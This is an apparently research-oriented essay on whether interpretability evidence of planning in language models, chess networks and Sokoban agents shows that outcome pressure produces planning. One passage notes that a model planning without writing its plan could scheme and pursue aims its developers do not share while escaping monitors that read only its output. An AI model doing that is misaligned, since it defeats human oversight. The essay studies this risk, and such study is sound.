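# The distillation confound in evidence of planning inside language models

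## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are neural networks that write text one word at a time, each word a likely continuation of the words before it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these networks, have reported that some models plan. In these reports, the network represents a word well before writing it, and that representation affects the words in between. But language models learn from text written by people, who plan when they write, and this makes it hard to work out what the reports prove. This problem is called the distillation confound.

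In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a representation of "rabbit" inside the network before the model began the second line. Later studies keep coming back to this couplet.

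When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, we can ask whether it planned the rhyme and, if so, where the planning came from. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan, but found evidence that it did. It presents this as evidence that models plan far ahead "even though models are trained to output one word at a time". The main problem is the contrast implied by "even though", because many of the couplets a model learns from were written by poets who chose a rhyme first and then wrote towards it. Information about where the line will end helps a network predict such a poet, even one word at a time.

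### How the models learn

The first stage of training uses existing text. Developers split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (both called "words" here), and have the network assign a probability to every possible next word at each position. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 1/2 and 4.6 if *p* is 1/100. Training adjusts the network's weights over a vast amount of text to reduce the total penalty. The resulting network is called a base model.

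Two further stages usually follow. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Distillation means training one system to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Those outputs can be game moves, word probabilities, or reasoning traces, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Engineers normally use the term for one machine learning from another, but pretraining on human text has the same form, with human writers as the teacher. The confound is named for this similarity.

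### How researchers look inside

As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each word position. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these activations. If a probe can use the activations at the end of a couplet's first line to predict the word that will end the second, then those activations already contain information about that word.

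Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but nobody would call that planning. This is why researchers are interested in interventions, in which they change the activations and see what happens to the text.

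Steering adds a direction to the activations. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use it in *What's the Plan?* to push a couplet towards a new rhyme. They take the average activation over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference, slightly enlarged, at a single position near the end of the first line. If the second line then tends to end in a "pain" rhyme, the activations at that position affect a word that comes several words later.

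Patching replaces activations with those from another run of the same network. For example, in a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" and whose second would normally end in "night", researchers can replace the activations at one position with those from a run that would end in a different rhyme. If the output changes to that rhyme, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts the position as a "causally active planning site". It uses a weaker label, "planning-compatible", for a position where a probe only predicts the coming rhyme much better than it does elsewhere.

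### What counts as planning

Planning means representing a later outcome and using that representation to shape the steps that lead to it. In a language model, planning has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation at an earlier position causes a particular later word or outcome. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose intermediate words that make the later word fit.

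Hanna and Ameisen require both, and two of their examples show why. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "accountant" causes the "an", the model has worked back from the goal. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation might stop "Austin" from appearing. But the word in between, "is", would have come next whatever the capital was, so the model hasn't worked back from "Austin" to choose it.

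The two-part definition is fairly easy to meet. A model could satisfy it with a single rhyme, without weighing alternatives, so evidence that a model holds a rhyme in advance is not yet evidence that it searches among possible lines and picks the best. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

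### Two kinds of pressure, and the confound

Prediction pressure is training that scores a model only on how well it predicts the next word of existing text. Outcome pressure is training that scores a model on the result of its own actions, without giving it examples of how to reach that result. People who ask whether planning can come from "optimization pressure alone" need to mean outcome pressure. An agent that earns a reward when a box reaches its target, and has never seen anyone push a box, is under outcome pressure. A model that predicts the next word of a sonnet is under prediction pressure, and the poet has already done the work of making the sonnet fit the form.

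Much text is planned text, meaning that its writer, human or machine, chose earlier words with a later goal in mind. Obvious examples are rhymed verse, detective stories, and computer programs that set up a variable on line 3 because line 40 uses it.

The confound arises when a planner produced the network's training targets. Planning found in such a network cannot by itself show that pressure for results produces planning. We should expect a capable network trained to match a planner's output to acquire some planning whether or not pressure for results alone would produce it, because planning is one good way to match that output. Let *H* be the hypothesis that pressure for results alone suffices, and *E* the discovery of planning in the network. Observing *E* multiplies the odds on *H* by P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*), which is close to 1 here. The ratio may not be exactly 1, since a world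 in which networks learn planning easily from text is perhaps also one in which they learn it easily from reward, but the shift in the odds is small compared with what people often infer from such a finding.

A model's planning can be real even if the model learned from text written by people who planned. A printed couplet may end in "rabbit", but it doesn't record that the poet thought of the word before writing the line. The network saw only the words, so training had to build whatever internal representation it now uses, and did so because that representation lowered the training loss. In that sense, optimization produced the mechanism. We don't know whether optimizing for results, with no planner's work to match, would also have produced it.

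This worry predates the couplet. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discussed when a trained network might itself come to run an optimization process, and listed the presence of humans as one factor. Because humans often act as optimizers, predicting them might require something like human judgment inside the network, and a system that can reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They added that modelling humans might help even on tasks not explicitly about people, so long as people generated the training data. This was conjecture at the time, with no experiment to support it, but nearly every language model since has been trained on data that people generated.

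### Three claims that get run together

A report that a model planned its rhyme tends to leave readers believing some mixture of the following:

1. The model plans.
2. The model's training targets already contained planning.
3. Outcome pressure, without any such targets, would have produced the planning.

The three claims need different evidence. To show that a model plans, researchers have to intervene on its activations. To show that its targets contained planning, they have to examine the training data, or at least what produced it. The claim about outcome pressure concerns a training run that nobody has carried out for most language models, and studying the finished network cannot replace that run.

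The truth of one claim also does not settle the others. A model trained on planned targets does not necessarily learn to plan. In the "a"/"an" test that Hanna and Ameisen ran on the Qwen-3 family of open models, the two smallest always chose "a", although their training text must have included "an accountant" many times. Planned targets also do not refute the claim about outcome pressure, just as watching someone do long division they learned at school does not show whether they would have invented it on their own, given enough sums.

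The difference is easier to see in game-playing networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that learned from the output of a search program, whereas Bush and colleagues examined a Sokoban agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why the origin of planning matters

Some theories hold that selection for performance tends to produce certain internal structures. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) coined that term for results of this kind, which describe what sort of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted such theorems to answer, among other questions, whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture.

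A partial answer exists for world models, which are internal models of what actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success on each goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable. They prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability *P* in its environment (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state), with an error of at most

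√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition with even odds and an agent that reaches 90% of the best success rate, the bound falls from about 0.24 at *n* = 11 to about 0.07 at *n* = 101, so longer goals require a more accurate model. The proof assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states, any of which the agent can reach from any other. The same paper shows that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be inferred from an agent's behaviour if the agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in the next step.

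Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee on every goal with good average performance, and extends the argument to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. Nayebi also points out that classical results in control theory showed that an optimal controller *can* use a world model or a running estimate of hidden facts, but not that it *must*. Finding a planning mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise proves only that such a network can contain one.

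I think planning in language models does not confirm the whole line of theory, because that inference goes wrong in two places.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds for any sufficiently competent agent, however it was trained. It applies equally to a network that became competent by copying a planner and to one that learned from reward, so the copy cannot test what selection for results does. The theorem also does not establish that an agent uses its world model to plan. To show that selection produces planning, and not only that it favours competence, theorists need networks that came to plan when planning was not in the training targets. Wentworth's programme already includes such checks on real systems, and he regards them as most useful when a theorem fails.

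Forecasts about which other systems will plan also depend on where planning comes from. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) and found that planning grew with size, and that only the largest model reliably chose "an". If planning comes mainly from planned text, we should expect it in large models trained on plenty of such text, and be much less sure about a robot controller that learns from raw trial and error. Planning might also level off somewhere near the depth that the text displays. If outcome pressure is enough to produce planning, it should appear wherever developers train hard on long tasks, including tasks no human has ever done, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at the human level.

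The origin of a model's ability to plan matters much less to someone deciding whether the model is safe to deploy. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers do not share, without alerting the monitors that read its output. A monitor that reads only the text will miss an unwritten plan whether the model learned to plan from human poetry or from reward.

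## The chess and Sokoban networks that set the comparison

Researchers have found signs of planning inside both the chess network and the Sokoban agent. These two networks make the distillation confound easier to see because we know exactly what signal trained each one.

### How a search program trains a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the two work together. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, collectively written **p**, and an estimate *v* of the game's result.

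The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, using the rules of chess to work out each new position. At each step, the search favours moves that it has visited less often, that the network rates as probable, and that led to good estimates on earlier passes. In training, AlphaZero made 800 passes before every move. A move that looks attractive but loses the queen three turns later ends up with few visits. The shares of visits that went to each first move form a probability distribution, **π**.

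The program plays both sides of a game this way and records the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term, the cross-entropy, trains the network to choose moves. If the search gave 600 of its 800 visits to a knight move, 150 to a queen move and 50 to a rook move, **π** would be (0.75, 0.19, 0.06). A network that gave those moves probabilities of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) would have a cross-entropy of about 1.40. The minimum is about 0.70, which the network reaches only by matching **π** exactly. If all 800 visits had gone to one move, the term would reduce to −log *p* for that move, the same penalty used to train a language model to predict the next word.

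In AlphaZero, the network learns from search and then guides the next round of search, so both improve together. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned outside such a loop. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on search results from an earlier model, which is distillation in the ordinary engineering sense, with a planner as the teacher.

The (*z* − *v*)² term scores the network on how well it predicts *z*, the result of a real game played by the search. It does not reward the network for achieving that result, so it is not outcome pressure.

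### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela's network can also play without search, choosing a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. A bot that played this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network represents its own later moves during that pass.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela's network gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves while a much smaller chess network gave each of them 10% or less. This removed positions where the winning move looks good at a glance. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it,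 and White mates by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has for each word. If the rook move affects the choice of the knight move, the activations for h4 should contain some trace of it. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. They patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed.

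Information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's square to the first move's. Deleting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also found heads that link squares a knight's move apart, and others for bishops and rooks. When they blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece would do once it arrived there.

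A probe also predicted the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Together, these results are good evidence of planning in the basic sense. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles where the network gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network weighs both lines. Cruz also traced the look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh seems to be near the limit, since a probe recovers it poorly from the trained network, though still better than from a random one.

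### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

Even with all of these measurements, Leela's network may not look ahead and may instead have stored a great many patterns that span several moves. A pattern such as "sacrifice the knight here, then mate with the rook there" only works if the rook can reach its square, so that square would matter causally and a probe could find it. A look-ahead procedure should generalise to unfamiliar positions, while stored patterns need many examples of each type. To separate the two cleanly, researchers would probably need to control which positions the network saw in training.

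Cruz's results give some support to both readings. The layer-12 head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which looks like a reusable procedure. But the network relies on different heads depending on whether the line ends in checkmate and on which moves share a square, which looks more like a collection of special cases. Cruz concedes that the evidence cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

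Jenner and colleagues' best defence is their choice of puzzles. They removed puzzles where a weak network could also find the first move, because Leela's network might have found those moves with simple heuristics. This filtering doesn't rule out the milder objection that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. They never claimed it accounts for more, and they say they don't understand how look-ahead combines with simple heuristics.

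Later work shows that a learned preference for safe moves can override look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, but the last layers replaced the solution, usually a sacrifice, with something safer. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. The training search was not the source of the error, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the same positions, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network had learned both look-ahead and the preference for safe moves from the same kind of data. The same could happen in a language model, so finding a planning mechanism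 in one does not establish how often that mechanism determines the output.

### Why the chess result cannot show that reward produces planning

Even if the look-ahead is genuine, the distillation confound still fully applies, because the network learned to match visit counts that already sum up hundreds of continuations. Those counts came from a planner that people had written, given the rules of chess and run before every move in the training data.

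AlphaZero did not have to learn to look ahead, because its search did that from the first game. Silver and colleagues' description of its learning as "tabula rasa" can obscure this, though the description is fair for chess knowledge, since AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games. Testing whether reward alone would produce look-ahead in chess would require removing the search, having the network choose moves on its own, and training it only on whether it won.

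Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed reward from training. They used Stockfish 16, a conventional chess search engine, to score every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. This produced 15 billion values and would have taken a single process about 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the values and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, without any explicit search during play. The planning is "amortized" in the sense that Stockfish did all the searching in advance. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this network may also have learned internal look-ahead, because it resembles Leela's in design and strength. If it did, the look-ahead could not be attributed to pressure to win, because the network played no games in training.

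### A Sokoban agent that learned from reward

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ask whether a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They leave the question open. Whether their own agent plans does not depend on the answer, because that agent had no planner to emulate.

In Sokoban the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. It had no search program, no demonstrations and no built-in model of what its actions would do.

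Training changed the agent's weights in the direction

(*g* − *v*) ∇ log *p*(*a*),

where *a* is the action the agent took, *p*(*a*) is the probability it had given that action, *g* is an estimate of the reward that followed, and *v* is the reward it had predicted. Both this rule and the chess loss work by changing the log probabilities of moves. In chess, the search decides how much weight each move gets. In Sokoban the weight depends on whether things went better or worse than predicted. After a bad push, the rule makes that push less likely next time, but contains no information about which push would have been better, let alone a whole route. This is outcome pressure.

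The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of neighbouring squares. Most later work uses a version with three layers, which runs through them three times before every action. Each run is called a tick. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had not trained on.

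Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The wait revealed nothing new about the board, yet the agents solved about 5% more of the harder levels. A planner should improve with extra time, but a clever enough set of rules of thumb might too, and Guez and colleagues did not look inside the network.

### Reading and changing the agent's plans

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent in much the same way and examined its internal workings to see whether it met their standard for planning.

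They began with probes. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and took as input only the 32 activations that belonged to that square. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly, so the network had done most of the computation needed to predict the agent's future moves.

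When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one, which suggests that it was evaluating its plans. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

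Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction pointing down the long route at its start. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of trials. When the choice concerned a box, the agent pushed it along the long route in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

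They also saved copies of the agent during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that gained from extra thinking time were the ones whose plans the probes could read well. The plans and the planning-like behaviour therefore developed together, in training driven only by reward.

The agent learned a method that resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the paths meet. Planning algorithms in reinforcement learning more often search forward from the current state. This difference is relevant to where the method came from, because the agent could not have copied it from a teacher.

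Another group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), trained their own DRC agent and found much the same. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they report a plan representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and they show that training rewards this.

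A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Parts of the memory, which the paper calls path channels, hold the planned direction of movement for each square. Learned filters extend a path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing it so that another route can take over. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same kinds of filter in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

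Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. A store of memorised patterns seems unlikely to allow this. The researchers argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that pursues a goal by internal optimisation.

### What the Sokoban result leaves open

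The Sokoban agent shows that outcome pressure can be enough to produce planning, but not that it usually is, and the agent had a good deal of help.

Much of the help came from the architecture. A box moves one square at a time, and the DRC's memory has a place for every square and a filter that connects each square with its neighbours. The network can therefore represent a route across the board in its memory and extend it over repeated ticks. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid with a flat memory, the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99%, and they found no gain from extra thinking time in a simpler flat-memory agent. The DRC's designers chose a structure that suits this puzzle, although they didn't design it to carry out a particular planning algorithm.

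Recurrence may matter less than the grid. In Guez and colleagues' tests, a large feedforward network, which has no memory between steps, solved 96% of levels, and Bush and colleagues report evidence that a network of this type plans too. They found similar evidence in a DRC with no extra ticks and in another DRC that played a simplified Pac-Man. All of these networks still act in grid worlds, and Bush and colleagues say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

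The reward also helped, because a point for each box on a target credits the agent for partial success long before it can finish a level. This gives much less guidance than a demonstration, but it divides the task into pieces that a person thought sensible. Sokoban is also fully visible and predictable, and the agent could practise for a billion steps. A network that writes text has no board on which to represent its route, so the results from these two games don't settle how planning would arise there.

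The comparison between the games is also uncontrolled because Leela's network and the DRC differ in task and architecture as well as training signal. We therefore cannot attribute any difference between their internal mechanisms to distillation. A fairer test would be to train the same architecture on the same game twice, once on a planner's moves and once on reward, and then compare the two networks' internal mechanisms. Guez and colleagues came close to this in 2019, when they also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert Sokoban player, but they measured only how well those networks predicted the expert's moves on new levels.

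## Checking that a model plans its rhymes

The distillation confound matters only if a language model plans. The best-known evidence that one does is the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote the second line. They also changed the model's activations and looked at what happened to the line.

### The carrot and the rabbit

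Individual numbers in a network's activations rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of what the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku compute. The transcoder has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at any moment. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The researchers could then follow the connections between features to trace which ones had contributed to a given word in the output.

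When the researchers traced back from "rabbit", they found that important features were active on the newline token between the two lines. Before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and settling on a rhyme only at the last word.

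This trace describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely last word, although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They tried the same change at other positions, but it had an effect only at the newline.

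That is forward planning, while the evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like", three words before "rabbit" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features on the newline also helped to produce "like", through features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and called the hunger "a powerful habit". This wording suits the new ending, since "like a starving habit" would make little sense.

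Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It usually adapted the rest of the line, at least somewhat, to fit the word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, "whose responses were never flawed" became "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the successes they list ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

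The result is weaker evidence of how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned the line, and the experiment can't show which. Across all the behaviours they studied, their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They describe the examples as existence proofs, which seems right. Outside researchers can't repeat the work because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so we need open models to get a broader picture.

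### Why a successful probe is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen make the two-part test more exact by requiring that, after *n* words, the planned word come at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. This excludes the next word, because every language model has to represent that word in some form.

They also show that a probe can be very misleading. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, it reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal didn't change.

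The probe had found information that correlates with the choice of animal but mostly doesn't control it. A plan spread over several positions could have survived the replacement, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge for plans made up of several features. But the words before the animal give little sign of planning either. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

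Couplets raise a further difficulty because a model can do something between planning the second line and improvising it. It can write most of the line without regard for the rhyme, then use the end of the first line to pick a final word that both rhymes and fits. This is easy for a transformer, since its attention heads can read from any earlier position. In such a model, a probe at the end of the first line would predict the rhyme, and changing the activations there would change the rhyme, even though none of the words in between were chosen to prepare for it. The evidence for planning therefore has to come mostly from those words in between.

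### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In the simplest case, only one word separates the prompt from the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions of professions and objects, then checked them by hand and rewrote some. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an", and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose it in more than 80% of those cases. When the model processed "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were active and fed into features that promote "an".

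Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the original features had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and a model can get it right without knowing the noun.

One objection is that the "accountant" feature might resemble the direction for "an" and so raise its probability directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding the model's other features fixed, so that the planning features could act only directly, and most of the effect disappeared. Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. Their other task begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and requires the model to choose "is" because the answer will be 1. The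 second objection is harder to believe for this task because "is 1" is not a stock phrase.

The dog task also separates a failure to plan from a failure at arithmetic. Small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but did not use it to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters chose "is" every time it was correct.

This ability varies by task. In Spanish, the model must choose between "el" and "la" before it writes the noun. No model in the family produced "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features. They think models learn to plan for particular tasks, starting with common ones where planning reduces the training loss most, rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism.

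Maar and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in much smaller models. They paired nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and steered the model at the end of a question whose natural answer was one of them. Steering towards "heart" made the model produce "heart" more often and shifted the article from "an" to "a". This happened in all 23 models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. The finding contradicts the Qwen-3 result less than it seems to, because Maar and colleagues measured a shift in frequency, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model's article was correct. Maar and colleagues also put two worked examples in each prompt, one with "a" and one with "an", which would have shown a weak model that both were possible.

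Steering might have changed only the article or verb, which then led the model to a different answer. Maar and colleagues checked this in Gemma3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of them lost. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they inserted "is" into the answer without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have influenced the number directly, as well as the verb. However, this question was an unusually good case. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

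Choosing "an" does not require fine-tuning, which matters for the confound. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of the Qwen-3 models, and from 1.7 billion parameters upwards these were slightly better at choosing "an" than the fine-tuned ones. The base models were worse on the dog task. The researchers attribute these differences to the data, because "an accountant" is typical of pretraining text, while fine-tuning emphasizes mathematics more.

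### Rhymes in open models

A couplet is harder, because the model has to keep track of a rhyme for a whole line. Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, each a set of words that rhyme with one another. For each family, they computed steering directions from 85 first lines and tested them on 20 others, sampling 50 second lines for each test line. When they steered at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. Only the models that were worst at rhyming did much worse.

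To test backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. The model then had to complete something like "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that it came from a poem. If the model had chosen those words to lead up to "trick", an "-ick" word should be more likely here than after lines written for other rhymes. This held for all 23 models. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

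This is a good test because the model can't look back at the first line once it is gone. But it may still make the model appear to plan more than it does. Many lines that end in "night" are about the night, so a steering direction averaged over them may include some of the topic as well as the sound, and a line about darkness will lead to "light" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme. The model may also start preparing the rhyme late. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry the rhyme information into the second line. In four couplets, patching these heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering at a point where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. The heads mostly have an effect towards the end of the line.

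These models also seem to plan for a sound more than for a word. Maar and colleagues tried steering towards "night" rather than "light", which rhymes with it. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues could separate "rabbit" from "habit".

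Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model completed the couplets with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme sound and turned up those for another. The model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fair evidence of forward planning.

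They next took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and cut the last word from each. They then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after both versions, though it should have done so more often after the steered one if its wording had set up the new rhyme. When the model finished the steered version without steering, it often went back to the original rhyme.

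Their traces of the model's features suggest why. The model began the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers turned these features up early in the line, larger models produced the rhyme more than two words too early. This is much closer to looking up the rhyme when it is needed than to composing the line to lead up to it.

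Steering changed the earlier words of the line, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models it changed them more than random sampling does. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign in their comparison that the new words helped. The best candidates for backward planning were short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active early enough to produce "in the" before "night". When the researchers used such features to steer ordinary stories, at most 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase leading up to it.

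### What happens at the newline

The position of a rhyme representation is some evidence of what the model uses it for. We would expect the activations at the last word of the first line to encode that word's sound even if the model never planned anything, because the model has just read the word. The newline has no sound, so if rhyme information there affects the second line, the model must have moved it there and then used it.

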